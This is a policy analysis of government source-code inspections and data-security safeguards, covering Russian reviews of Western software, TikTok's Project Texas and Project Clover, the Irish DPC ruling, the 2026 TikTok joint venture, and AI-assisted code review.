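Western companies had been making similar offers for years. In January 2003 Microsoft launched its Government Security Program, which gives governments controlled access to the source code of Windows and other products. NATO and a Russian organisation called Atlas were early members, according to Microsoft (2003). China joined the following month. By September it had a lab in Beijing for reviewing the code, and Microsoft's *China Information Technology Security Certification Center Source Code Review Lab Opened* (2003) listed seven Chinese partners with access,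 including institutes attached to two ministries. Microsoft later promised a facility in Beijing where government experts could test and analyse its products closely (*New Beijing Transparency Center announced*).

The programme now includes more than 40 countries and international organisations, with four centres and a read-only website, according to Microsoft's *Government Security Program*. The company suggests that agencies use the website to "look for or validate vulnerabilities" (Microsoft). Microsoft confirmed in August 2025 that it had retired its centres in China and that nobody had visited one since 2019, according to Claims Journal (2025).

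Russia made code review a condition of sale for many security products. FSTEC, its defence agency for countering cyber espionage, reviewed the code of 13 Western products between 1996 and 2013 and 28 in the three years to mid-2017, according to Reuters' *More Tech Giants Are Bowing to Russian Demands for Security Secrets* (2017). The FSB also approves technology for sale, and a company that refuses its requests for code can wait indefinitely for approval. IBM, Cisco, SAP, McAfee and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) all allowed reviews. American companies valued the Russian market enough to lobby Washington to soften new sanctions on dealing with the FSB, according to Reuters' *Tech Giants Have Been Lobbying to Soften a Ban* (2017).

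The review of ArcSight caused the most alarm. ArcSight is an HPE program that collects activity records from across a network and warns analysts of possible attacks. The Pentagon used it to guard several networks, including one that carries classified messages. In 2016 HPE let a Russian testing company, Echelon, read the source code on behalf of FSTEC so that HPE could sell ArcSight to Russia's public sector. Reuters' *HP Enterprise Let Russia Scrutinize Cyberdefense System Used by Pentagon* (2017) revealed the review. HPE had not told the Pentagon agency that runs the networks, and its contracts did not require it to. The agency had not asked to see the code before buying ArcSight.

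### What a reviewer can take away

A reviewer who finds a flaw can report it or keep it secret. Former ArcSight employees feared that Russia might find a flaw it could use to stop the program from warning analysts of an attack. Echelon's directors wrote in 2014 that they had found vulnerabilities in half of the software they reviewed.

The companies replied that they controlled how the reviews were carried out. HPE held its reviews at one of its own research centres outside Russia, under close supervision, and let no code leave the building. SAP banned recording devices and even pencils, according to Reuters' *Tech firms let Russia probe software widely used by US government* (2018). Such rules prevent a reviewer from copying a large program, which would take months to study properly. They do much less to stop a skilled engineer from remembering a single flaw, which can be described in a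 sentence. A security executive at Trend Micro, which refused a Russian review of one of its products, said his company employed people who could spot an exploitable weakness very quickly.

Echelon's president, Alexey Markov, said his team had to report vulnerabilities to the Russian government but always told the developer first so it could fix them. FSTEC confirmed this. If everyone follows the procedure, the product becomes safer, much as Huawei's did when British inspectors reported flaws. But nobody outside the team can check that it has reported every flaw it found. HPE said the review found no "backdoor vulnerabilities", but that does not rule out its having found ordinary ones.

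There is no public evidence that any of these reviews led to an attack. Reuters asked officials and security experts about this for all three of its investigations and found no example. Since many people were looking for one, this is some evidence that the reviews were safe, but it is weak because it is rarely clear from an attack how the attacker learned of the flaw. Some experts thought that hackers had easier ways into a network than studying source code, and that a flaw in ArcSight would not by itself get them past the Pentagon's other defences.

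The closest thing to evidence of harm comes from a different Microsoft scheme, which tells security companies about flaws early so they can prepare protection. Microsoft suspected Chinese members of leaking details in 2012, and again in 2021 before a worldwide attack on its email servers. In 2025 hackers broke into more than 400 organisations through its SharePoint software, and Microsoft investigated whether members had leaked again. It did not publish a conclusion, but it stopped sending sample attack code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China, which has required reports within 48 hours since 2021. Members received descriptions of known flaws, whereas a code reviewer has to find them, so the suspected leaks do not show that code review is equally dangerous. They do suggest that a private inspector's promise of secrecy gives little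 protection if its government can demand the results.

Several companies decided the risk was too great. Symantec stopped all government reviews in 2016 because it thought Echelon was not independent enough of the Russian state, and as a result it did little business in Russia. McAfee had ended them too by late October 2017. Fortune (2017) reported that lawmakers were asking about the ArcSight review. ArcSight's new owner, Micro Focus, sharply restricted reviews. The Pentagon acknowledged in a letter to a senator that Russian and Chinese reviews might help those countries find vulnerabilities. Congress then passed a law in 2018 requiring the Pentagon's suppliers to disclose such reviews.

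### Trade rules against demanding source code

American officials told Reuters in 2017 that they generally had no legal power to stop a company from showing its code to Russia. Trade agreements address the problem by forbidding governments to ask companies for their code.

The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, in force since 2020, has one of the broadest bans on governments demanding source code. Under Article 19.16, no member may require access to another member's privately owned source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, "as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use of that software". The exceptions are also wide, and a regulator or court may still demand the code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" if it guards against unauthorised disclosure. The digital trade chapter does not apply to government purchasing, and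 a separate article lets each country take measures it considers necessary for its essential security.

Russia is not a member, but its demands are a useful test of the wording. The ArcSight review concerned sales to the public sector, so the purchasing exception would probably have covered it. A general rule that foreign firewalls must pass a code review before import would break the ban unless Russia cited its security, which it surely would. It is also unclear whether the article protects an AI model's weights, since they are not source code and may not count as an algorithm expressed in source code.

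The United States used to promote the same ban at the World Trade Organization, where a large group of members was negotiating digital trade rules. In October 2023 it withdrew its support, along with proposals on the free movement of data. The trade representative's office said Congress and regulators needed room to decide how to regulate large technology companies. Business groups objected that other governments would feel free to demand American code. The text the negotiators published in July 2024 contained no source code ban, and the United States did not endorse the text.

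Such demands have spread to India, which since April 2025 has required makers of internet-connected security cameras to submit hardware, software and source code to approved laboratories before sale. Officials were mainly worried about Chinese spying, but the rule applies to manufacturers from every country. In January 2026 Reuters reported that India was also considering security standards for smartphones that would include source code review, and that Apple and Samsung were among the companies opposing them. The government denied that it planned to force phone makers to hand over their code and said it was still consulting the industry.

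### The reciprocity problem

A government that demands to see foreign code gives other governments a reason to demand the same. Rosenzweig (2017), a former homeland security official, called the ArcSight review "deeply troubling" in *Source Code Review for Thee... But Not For Me*, but conceded that Russia's request seemed reasonable on its face. Russia wanted to know whether HPE had hidden a back door for American intelligence, just as Britain wanted to know what was in Huawei's equipment. The American government also audits source code for some defence contracts.

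American officials feared that a supervised visit would teach Russia how to attack American software, yet they did not accept that permanent access to Kaspersky's code would make the company's software safe to use. Both positions can be correct, because an attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a government seeking reassurance has to rule out every serious flaw and any later abuse by the owner. Time spent reading code is therefore more useful to an attacker than to a government seeking reassurance, and two hostile governments that exchanged inspections could each give away more than they gained.

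How much a company gave away by showing its code would depend on where else the product was used. ArcSight was a particularly bad program to show Russia because the Pentagon relied on it. A version made only for Russian customers, sharing little code with the Pentagon's, would have been much safer to show but more expensive to maintain. In the opposite case, Britain's inspectors learned of hundreds of flaws in equipment from a company that sold similar products around the world, including in China, and Beijing could reasonably have objected. A government can also stop its companies from agreeing to such inspections. China, for example, classes TikTok's recommendation algorithm as a controlled export, which may let Beijing block foreign access to it.

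## TikTok's safeguards in operation in the United States and Europe, 2022 to 2025

In 2022 TikTok drafted an agreement with CFIUS under which Oracle would have inspected its source code. The American government never signed it, but TikTok put much of it into practice under the name Project Texas. It later built a similar system for European users, called Project Clover. TikTok paid outside companies to monitor each system, yet users' data still reached China in ways the company had denied or promised to stop. Journalists, employees and TikTok itself revealed these leaks, and there seems to be no public account of an outside inspector finding one.

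### Project Texas without an agreement

TikTok began the project in March 2021. It created TikTok U.S. Data Security (TikTok USDS), a subsidiary whose staff would control Americans' data and the systems that recommend and moderate videos. Oracle would host these systems in its cloud and check what went in and out. TikTok's *Protecting U.S. National Security Interests*, the company's summary as of January 2024, gives the order in which the controls arrived:

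- May 2022: TikTok set up USDS as a department.
- June 2022: TikTok sent all new protected data about Americans to systems run by Oracle or USDS, but kept copying it to its own servers in Virginia and Singapore.
- October 2022: the copying stopped.
- January 2023: TikTok restricted access to its systems in Oracle's cloud to USDS staff and opened a centre in Maryland where Oracle could inspect source code.
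- July 2023: Oracle began to review the source code of the whole app.

Protected data includes email addresses, private messages, viewing habits and IP addresses, which identify an internet connection and show roughly where it is. Exceptions to the protections include messages to people abroad, which have to leave Oracle's cloud, and legal work, for which USDS can let other staff see protected data.

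By May 2024 TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS) had more than 2,000 employees, up from about 700 in January 2023. Oracle was reading source code at four centres in the United States, Britain and Australia, and could shut the app down for Americans by stopping all data flows. These details come from *Has TikTok Implemented Project Texas?* (Perault, 2024), which relied on a briefing by TikTok and disclosed that the company helped fund the research centre Perault ran.

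Even by TikTok's own account, several safeguards were unfinished. TikTok had not deleted all the older American data from its foreign servers, and the auditor checking the deletion had not finished. Oracle's planned "sandbox", a wrapper around the app for extra security and monitoring, was incomplete. USDS had no independent board because the US government had not approved TikTok's nominees.

The worst gap was that the government had not agreed to receive the inspectors' findings. Under the plan, Oracle would report risks to officials, who could then investigate. Without an agreement, an Oracle engineer who noticed a suspicious change to the recommendation engine could officially report it only to TikTok, Oracle's own customer. Huawei's inspectors, by contrast, reported directly to the British government. Project Texas also lacked the compliance monitor and annual compliance auditor that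 the draft called for, because there was no agreement to comply with. TikTok could still be punished under American consumer law for misleading the public about its safeguards, Perault noted, but someone would first have to discover that it had done so.

Three security companies, HaystackID, OnDefend and Mandiant, later joined Oracle as inspectors. HaystackID examined TikTok's mobile and web apps, evaluated its network gateways and tested the security of its source code inside the inspection centres, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Independent Review Validates TikTok U.S. Data Security’s Compliance Efforts*. That article relies on HaystackID's own description of its work. Much less is public about what OnDefend and Mandiant did. Neither Oracle nor any of the three companies appears to have published a technical report that an outsider could check. The British reports on Huawei gave figures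 that anyone could dispute, whereas Americans mostly had a list of what inspectors had examined.

### How American data still reached China

The best-known leak from TikTok came before the controls were in place. In June 2022 BuzzFeed News reported on recordings of more than 80 internal meetings, leaked by an employee or someone close to the meetings. In them, employees described how engineers in China had accessed American users' data between September 2021 and January 2022. TikTok did not yet claim to have closed off this access, so the recordings are little evidence of whether Project Texas worked. They do show that TikTok's earlier assurances about a well-guarded American data store were less reliable than they sounded.

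In the summer of 2022, in the middle of the changeover, a ByteDance team that investigated staff misconduct tracked journalists to find out who was leaking documents to the press. The team looked up the IP addresses of at least two journalists, one who had worked at BuzzFeed News and one at the Financial Times, and of a few people connected to them. It was checking whether any of them had been near the employees it suspected, but it failed to identify the leakers this way.

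Forbes reported in October 2022 that the team had planned to monitor the locations of particular Americans, and TikTok publicly disputed the story. ByteDance then hired an outside law firm to investigate. In December, ByteDance admitted what had happened and dismissed four employees, two in China and two in the United States.

USDS already existed that summer and new data was going to Oracle, but TikTok was still copying it to its older servers and had not yet barred employees outside USDS from accessing it. The later rule, if TikTok enforced it, would have kept the Beijing employees from seeing IP addresses, which count as protected data. It would have been less effective against a USDS employee with a legitimate login who agreed to look up a reporter as a favour.

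Former employees described other routes. One data scientist told Fortune in 2024 that he had emailed spreadsheets about hundreds of thousands of American users to colleagues in Beijing roughly every two weeks. He left in September 2022, so this too happened before the access rule. The New York Times reported in 2023 that TikTok staff had posted users' driving licences and other personal details in Lark, ByteDance's internal messaging system, which stored the material on servers in China as of late 2022.

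A Wall Street Journal report of January 2024 is more damaging to Project Texas, because the controls were in force by then. Current and former employees told the newspaper that managers sometimes instructed staff to share data with ByteDance colleagues outside the official channels, sometimes including email addresses, birth dates and IP addresses. If this is right, employees bypassed the controls with their managers' approval. The newspaper also reported that engineers in China changed the recommendation algorithm so often that USDS staff struggled to check every change. TikTok had told Perault that USDS staff did all the training that used Americans' protected data, inside Oracle's cloud. Even under that arrangement, engineers elsewhere could influence the result through the code they wrote for the training.

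Project Texas did not cover some of the data TikTok held on American creators. Forbes reported in 2023 that TikTok had stored tax and payment details of American video creators in China. In reply to questions from two senators, TikTok said that its definition of protected data left out some information about creators who joined its commercial programmes. An inspector could therefore have confirmed that TikTok followed every rule of Project Texas while a creator's social security number was stored on a server in China.

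### Project Clover and NCC Group

In 2023 TikTok started Project Clover for users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), Britain and Switzerland. TikTok (2024) expected to spend more than €12 billion on it over ten years. By default the company stores these users' data in what it calls the European Enclave. In a letter to the Danish parliament, TikTok said it was hosting the enclave in the United States while it built data centres in Europe.

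Gateways around the enclave control which employees can reach the data and which kinds of data can leave. TikTok hired NCC Group, a British cybersecurity company, to oversee them. NCC's work has several parts:

- It watches the gateways around the clock for suspicious attempts to get in.
- It audits TikTok's access controls and monitors flows of data out of the enclave.
- It checks the code of the gateways and the security of the cloud systems behind them.
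- It reviews what authorised TikTok employees do with their access.

NCC Group's job is broader than reading source code, and in one respect better, because NCC can see data moving. But NCC Group says its role includes advice as well as assurance, and it also runs part of the security service for the gateways. So it is partly checking a system it helps to operate, for a client that pays it. Its findings may still be right, but a suspicious government would want somebody else to check them.

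The public has seen little of those findings. According to a company announcement carried by SecurityInfoWatch, *NCC Group signs three-year Project Clover contract extension with TikTok*, NCC identified "areas for improvement" and TikTok fixed them on an agreed timetable. In February 2025 NCC published a summary of one assessment, *Project Clover Data Collection Assessment Executive Summary*. Its testers examined what data TikTok's Android, iPhone and web apps collected, whether the European privacy policy listed all of it, and where the apps sent it. This kind of test can detect an app that secretly sends data to a server in China, but it can't show what employees do with the data after it reaches an approved server.

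### The Irish decision

TikTok has its main European establishment in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) enforces the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, against it. In September 2021 the DPC began investigating transfers of European users' data to China. On 2 May 2025 it announced fines totalling €530 million and an order to suspend the transfers unless TikTok brought them into line with the law within six months (Data Protection Commission, 2025).

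The case was about remote access. TikTok said it stored the data in the United States and Singapore, but ByteDance employees in China could view some of it. The DPC treated this access as a transfer to China because it meant computers there were processing the data.

EU law allows such a transfer to a country that lacks the EU's general approval only if the company ensures protection "essentially equivalent" to that in Europe. TikTok relied on standard contracts and technical safeguards. Its own lawyers had acknowledged in their assessment that China's laws on terrorism, espionage, cybersecurity and intelligence fell short of European standards. TikTok argued that these laws did not apply to data stored abroad, even when someone in China was viewing it. The DPC found that TikTok had not assessed Chinese law well enough to rely on this argument, and fined the company €485 million for the transfers.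 The other €45 million was for a privacy policy that, until December 2022, did not tell users that staff in China could see their data.

The Irish regulator, the DPC, did not find that Chinese officials had obtained European users' data. TikTok swore in court that no Chinese authority had ever asked it for that data, and the DPC did not need to contest this because the law requires the company to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" that the data is safe. The DPC could therefore rule against TikTok because its proof was inadequate, whereas the inspectors in Banbury could not complain of a flaw until they had found one.

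NCC's monitoring could not solve that problem, because even gateways that worked perfectly would let through the data that TikTok had approved for staff in China, and the state might demand it from them. DIGIT quoted a TikTok executive, Christine Grahn, who asked, if Project Clover and NCC's monitoring were insufficient, "what would be considered sufficient?" On the DPC's reasoning, TikTok would probably have to keep employees in China away from the data or show that Chinese law cannot reach it, and more monitoring would do neither.

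### The data that TikTok had stored in China

Throughout the inquiry, TikTok wrongly told the DPC that it stored no European user data in China. TikTok discovered the error in February 2025, the same month the DPC sent its draft decision to other European regulators. The DPC says TikTok informed it in April, but the High Court judge Rory Mulcahy gave the date as 21 March in *TikTok Technology Limited v Data Protection Commission* (2025).

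Some users' personal data reached servers in China through OnCall, an internal helpdesk where TikTok employees reported technical problems. Some support agents pasted the data into the form's description box instead of summarising the issue. A small number of these cases involved Europeans. TikTok moved the data out of the country and restricted access to it from China. It later said that its own teams had found the problem through monitoring set up under Project Clover.

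That counts in the project's favour, since a company that wanted to hide the data could have quietly deleted it. But the DPC had spent more than three years on an inquiry whose scope depended on a false statement, and had not found the error itself. Its decision covered only remote access.

On 4 July 2025 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened a second inquiry into the storage. Its *DPC announces inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited’s transfers* (2025) listed the duty to cooperate with the regulator and the rules on transfers among the provisions at issue. Investigators have since carried out an inspection at TikTok's offices, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*.

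### The appeal

TikTok appealed against the first decision and asked the court to suspend the transfer ban during the appeal. It estimated that the ban would cost its companies about $4.8 billion in lost profit and extra staffing, and would force it to move thousands of jobs out of China. Mulcahy granted the suspension in November 2025. The judge thought the risk to users during a short delay did not appear significant, partly because the DPC had found that TikTok failed to prove the data was safe, not that it was unsafe. According to RTÉ, the Supreme Court left the suspension in place in April 2026.

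This hearing gave outsiders their best chance to test NCC's work. NCC's privacy director, Stephen Bailey, explained to the court how TikTok replaced identifying details with codes so that staff in China could not tell whose data they saw. A German professor of computer security, hired by TikTok, judged NCC's testing method appropriate. The DPC's technical expert, Paul Hunton, objected that TikTok had not provided enough detail to assess the risks and said he could not rule out access by the Chinese state. Mulcahy excluded Hunton's evidence because the DPC had not based its decision on those points. The court also kept commercially sensitive details confidential. No court has yet decided which expert was right.

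The High Court ruled on the appeal itself in June 2026. It upheld the findings that TikTok had broken the law, and confirmed that a regulator may fault a company's assessment of foreign law without making its own. But it cancelled the orders about future transfers and sent them back to the DPC. *The TikTok Decision* (2026), by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the DPC had wrongly refused to consider one of TikTok's expert opinions on Chinese law, and had concluded without giving reasons that Project Clover made no difference to the remedy. The ruling doesn't establish that the safeguards work, but if the DPC still thinks they are not enough, it must now explain why.

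The transfers can continue while the DPC reconsiders the ban (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*). At the end of June the DPC promised a decision "in the coming period" (The News International, 2026, *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review*). Neither that decision nor a result of the second inquiry seems to have followed by late 2026.

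The High Court dealt with the fines in a separate judgment on 30 June 2026. TikTok may take a long time to pay whatever it finally owes. Irish fines become payable only after a court confirms them, and by September 2026 the DPC had collected barely €20 million of the about €4.5 billion in fines it had imposed on all companies, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

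### Could inspectors have caught the leaks?

Reading the source code would have revealed almost none of these incidents. The software worked as its developers intended when an auditor looked up a journalist's IP address, a manager asked for a spreadsheet or a support agent filled in a form. Proof that Oracle had reviewed the exact code in use would have helped just as little.

Other kinds of inspection had a better chance of catching this misuse. TikTok's systems presumably recorded who looked up whose data, and a reviewer with those records could have asked why a misconduct team was opening reporters' accounts. But the reviewer would have needed to know that the accounts belonged to reporters, and an employee who was careful to hide the misuse would have given a plausible reason for the search. NCC now reviews employees' activity in Europe, so it might notice similar misuse there.

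The OnCall helpdesk should have been easier to check. An inspector could have asked for a list of every system in China where European support agents could enter text, then searched those systems for email addresses and account names. This takes little skill, but someone has to be assigned to do it. Public descriptions of NCC's job focus on the enclave, its gateways and the people authorised to use them, and it is unclear whether the job also covered the helpdesk. It is also unclear when the agents entered the data, so NCC may not have been working for TikTok at the time.

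Data sharing on a manager's instructions is the hardest kind to detect. Monitoring at the gateway covers only what passes through it, and staff can avoid it by using email, chat or a photograph of a screen. The journalists had an advantage over the inspectors because employees talked to them. An inspection regime could give inspectors the same advantage by granting them the right to interview staff in private and protecting those who speak. CFIUS agreements already provide for private meetings with a company's security officers, but TikTok had no such agreement.

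Oracle or NCC may have stopped dozens of leaks that the public never heard about. Inspectors usually report problems to the client, who fixes them quietly, so the public hears mainly about the leaks that reporters discover. But a government that distrusts TikTok can't give the company credit for repairs it doesn't know about, and the US government had declined the role in which it would have learned of them.

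## The 2026 TikTok joint venture

The government took on a version of that role in January 2026, when a new joint venture took over TikTok's American app. A 2024 law would have banned the app unless ByteDance gave up control of it, and President Trump put off enforcing that law four times before he announced a deal. *Executive Order 14352—Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* (Trump, 2025) approved the plan and made the Attorney General the recipient of whatever information the venture and its security partners must give the government. Oracle therefore now has an official to report to, which it lacked before. The parties do not appear to have published the agreement that sets out what Oracle must report.

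### The owners and the licence

Silver Lake's launch announcement, *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, lists three managing investors with 15% each: Oracle, the American private equity firm Silver Lake, and MGX, an investment company from the United Arab Emirates. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the law would treat the venture as foreign-controlled. Eight other investors share the remaining 35.1%. ByteDance is still the largest single shareholder, as Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) pointed out.

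ByteDance chooses one of the seven directors and has no seat on the board's security committee, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The directors include TikTok's global chief executive, Shou Chew, and an Oracle executive.

The venture runs only part of TikTok's American business. TikTok's global company keeps advertising, marketing and online shopping, and manages the connection that lets Americans and foreigners see each other's videos. Some American staff moved to a separate company that ByteDance still owns, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations (report)*.

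ByteDance also kept the recommendation engine, which the venture uses under a licence. An outright sale would have stopped ByteDance from running TikTok in other countries, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's deal to save TikTok* (2025). China had also signalled that it would not allow a sale, because it classes the algorithm as a controlled export. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump thanked Xi Jinping for "ultimately, approving the Deal". The venture may pay ByteDance up to half of its American profits for the licence, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Gordon's *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* (2026).

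The licence appears to conflict with the 2024 law, which bans "cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm" between ByteDance and the new owner. Trump determined that the deal complied because the venture would operate the algorithm itself. *Newly Signed Deal Offers Pathway for Chinese Company ByteDance* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute critical of China, argued that the deal probably did not comply. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, so for now the President's view prevails.

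### What changed from the 2022 draft

| | 2022 draft and Project Texas | 2026 venture |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of TikTok USDS | ByteDance, through TikTok | Outside investors 80.1%, ByteDance 19.9% |
| Owner of the recommendation engine | ByteDance | ByteDance, under licence to the venture |
| Home of the engine and Americans' data | Oracle's cloud | Oracle's cloud |
| Training on Americans' data | USDS staff | The venture |
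| Source code review | Oracle | The venture, with Oracle's help |
| Outside checks | A compliance monitor and an annual auditor | Cybersecurity auditors hired by the venture |
| Government contact | CFIUS agencies | The Attorney General |

The main change is ownership, which could help. The venture's managers answer to a board that ByteDance does not control, so an employee who refuses to share data outside the official channels has less to fear than under Project Texas.

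The inspection looks weaker on paper than the 2022 plan, under which Oracle was to read the code as a contractor with duties to the government. Now the venture reviews the code it runs, with help from Oracle, which also owns 15% of the venture, sits on its board and sells it cloud services. Oracle would lose money if it found something bad enough to take TikTok offline. Trump partly anticipated this problem in his order, which called for a CFIUS agreement to align certain investors' financial incentives with compliance. How that agreement works is not public.

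The outside auditors will certify the venture's security programme against standard frameworks such as ISO 27001. These frameworks are useful for checking who can log in to a system and how the company handles a break-in, but they do not test whether a video feed favours a government.

### What retraining can remove

The venture has promised to retrain the recommendation engine on American users' data. Suppose an employee in Beijing had typed the weight b = 0.5 into the earlier toy engine to push a favoured topic. If the venture discards both weights and retrains the engine on records of what Americans watch, the planted number disappears. Retraining has an advantage over inspection because it can remove the manipulation without anyone having to find it.

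Retraining works fully only if it starts from scratch. Engineers often save money by adjusting the existing weights instead, which could preserve some effects of ByteDance's training. The venture has not disclosed which method it uses. Its records of American viewing also reflect what the old engine recommended, since users couldn't watch videos the app never showed them. If the old engine suppressed a subject, the new one will have little evidence that anyone likes that subject.

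Retraining also doesn't change the model's design. ByteDance's engineers chose which signals the engine uses and what it is optimized for. Cotter (2025), in *Trump's deal will fundamentally change the TikTok For You algorithm going forward*, described how TikTok's developers turn broad goals such as "user value" into things a computer can measure, mainly whether users come back and how long they stay. Training finds the weights that best predict those results, but it doesn't test whether they were the right results to pursue.

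The venture may not retrain other models. Trump's order requires retraining for recommendation models "that use United States user data", which might not include a classifier (a program that sorts videos into categories) trained only on the videos themselves. Suppose ByteDance supplied such a classifier to label some videos as low quality, so that a filter could drop them before ranking. If its designers had trained it to give videos about Tibet that label, the ranking model would never score those videos, however well the venture had retrained it.

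ByteDance may also keep sending new code. An update can change the signals, the objective or the training program, so the venture would have to inspect each update and perhaps retrain again.

FDD noted that TikTok had already retrained its algorithm on American data. In early February 2026, a TikTok spokeswoman said the algorithm had not changed since the new investors took over. By March, the venture's top lawyer was telling the White House that retraining was under way. There seems to be no public record that the venture has finished it.

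### Senator Markey's letters

Edward Markey, a Democratic senator, had opposed the 2024 law as rushed and wanted TikTok to stay online, but he thought the security risk was real. On 29 May 2026 he wrote to the venture and to Oracle.

In the letter to the venture, Markey (2026) asked for a copy of the licence. He asked whether ByteDance had handed over its code once or would keep supervising it, and which company would design and train each model. He asked about ranking, but also about moderation, video classification and the choice of candidates for the feed, which are the places where a filter like the one above could sit. He also asked about the first review of ByteDance's original code, which the venture had not said it had finished, and what data about users or models would flow back to ByteDance.

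Markey (2026) told Oracle's two chief executives that the company had refused repeated requests to brief his staff. He asked whether Oracle's employees would read the code themselves or only confirm that the venture had read it.

Markey requested answers by 18 June, but neither company appears to have published any as of December 2026. They may have replied privately, and the lack of a published reply does not show that the safeguards are failing. But without answers, outsiders don't know whether the first review is complete, so they cannot tell whether anyone has read the code that now chooses Americans' videos.

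### The urgent patch

Markey also described how ByteDance could defeat the review by sending the venture a critical security update that secretly manipulates the algorithm. The venture would have to either release the update immediately, manipulation included, or leave users exposed to hackers while it inspected the code. Kaspersky's proposed reviewer would have faced a similar choice with every urgent antivirus update.

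The venture could make the trap less dangerous by insisting that security fixes arrive separately from all other changes, which would leave reviewers a few hundred lines to read instead of many thousands. It could also refuse to rush its review of any "fix" that touches the ranking code. It could write its own patches, if its engineers know the code well enough and the licence allows it. Or it could release an update first, inspect it afterwards and withdraw it if something is wrong. This is more tolerable when the threat is manipulation rather than spying, because a feed that is skewed for two days probably does limited harm outside the last days of an election, while nobody can take back stolen messages. The public does not know which of these precautions, if any, the venture takes.

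### Who accepted the safeguards

The Trump administration has defended the deal mainly by pointing to American control and Oracle's role. Peter Navarro, the president's trade adviser, called Oracle "the great firewall of America", according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle’s Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025).

The fullest legal defence of the joint venture is *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), by the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law. In July 2026 the office concluded that a 2022 ban on TikTok on government devices no longer applied. It argued that ByteDance, as a minority shareholder, could not overturn the board's security rules, that ByteDance's staff and systems were barred from "directly accessing or retrieving data" in the secured American environment, and that outside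 experts audited the venture. In August the White House budget director, Vought, told agencies in *Rescission of M-23-13* (2026) that TikTok was allowed on government devices.

The lawyers took these facts about the safeguards from a letter dated 6 March by the venture's own general counsel. They gave their advice four days later and cited no inspection report. They acknowledged that different facts could undermine their reading of the law.

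They also argued that the app's current code could no longer be attributed to ByteDance because the venture was retraining the engine. This confuses the code with the weights. Retraining changes the weights, but the code stays as ByteDance wrote it unless somebody rewrites it. The general counsel's letter also mentioned "updating" the algorithm, which might include some rewriting, but the opinion gives no details.

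In 2024 the same department had told a court that source code review could not make TikTok safe. Since the technical safeguards are largely the same, the new ownership must explain most of its change of position. *TikTok reversal exposes limits of security claims* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, drew that conclusion. The administration can fairly answer that ownership was always part of the security problem, because an owner can give orders. Privacy advocates were still worried. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) saw "very little benefit for very high risk" in putting TikTok on official phones, according to EPIC's *FedScoop* (2026).

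TikTok's 2024 privacy policy let other companies in its group access user data remotely only on an "as needed" basis. *Decoding the Legalese* (2026), a study of corporate privacy policies, found that the venture's 2026 version had dropped those words. The change weakens the promise to users, but it does not show that anyone in China has gained access.

### What outsiders could learn about the feed

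The first public accusation of manipulation was against the American owners. In late January 2026 users complained that TikTok was suppressing videos critical of Trump and of immigration raids, and many blamed Oracle's founder Larry Ellison, an ally of the president. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said his office had confirmed cases of suppression, and he asked the state's justice department to investigate. The venture blamed a power failure at a data centre.

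In Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?*, eight academics tested the censorship claims by tracking posts and views for political keywords such as "ICE" and "Epstein" and for harmless ones such as "recipe" and "Oscar". Posts on every topic fell to almost nothing on 25 January and then recovered, which fits a power failure much better than censorship. The researchers could not rule out that TikTok had removed small numbers of posts, or had disfavored one side without changing the total for a keyword. They also had no access to private messages, where some users said the app had blocked the word "Epstein". Lead author Benjamin Guinaudeau said TikTok could claim almost anything about changes to its algorithm "and we can't verify it", according to NHPR's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026).

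A stronger method is to create dummy accounts and record what the app shows them. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues ran 323 such experiments before the venture existed and reported them in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026). Some accounts first watched up to 400 videos from either Republican or Democratic creators, according to PsyPost. The researchers collected more than 280,000 recommended videos over 27 weeks and found a systematic partisan skew.

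The experiments cannot establish why the feed was skewed. An engine built only to keep people watching could produce the same result if one party's videos were more gripping. But the experiments provide a baseline, so someone could repeat them on the retrained engine and measure the difference without TikTok's permission or access to its code. No one appears to have published such a comparison yet.

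### AI code review and the two billion lines

In 2024, the Justice Department argued against code review partly on the grounds that TikTok had about two billion lines of code, which Oracle thought would take three years to review. AI has made that objection much weaker.

Language models process text in fragments called tokens. At roughly ten tokens a line, two billion lines come to 20 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, a model could read all the code once for $100,000. A careful review would need many passes and much extra reasoning, but even $10 million, a hundred times as much, would be small next to the billions that TikTok and Oracle had already spent on protecting American data, according to Bloomberg Law.

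AI reviewers also find real flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase.

AI can also prove that certain flaws are absent, which ordinary code review cannot do. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project in which Anthropic's model Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. A computer can check every step of such a proof. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs first, because nobody can prove that a faulty program is sound. Experts once needed 20 person-years to verify one operating system kernel, seL4.

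The proofs have limits. One shows that test programs built from a particular library cannot crash with a memory error, but only if they do one thing at a time and the input stays below a set size. TikTok's code is also far larger than a typical library, and the venture would have to update its proofs as the code changed. It could still start with the parts most exposed to attack, such as the code that opens videos uploaded by strangers. AI would also help with the urgent patch, since a model can read a few hundred changed lines in minutes.

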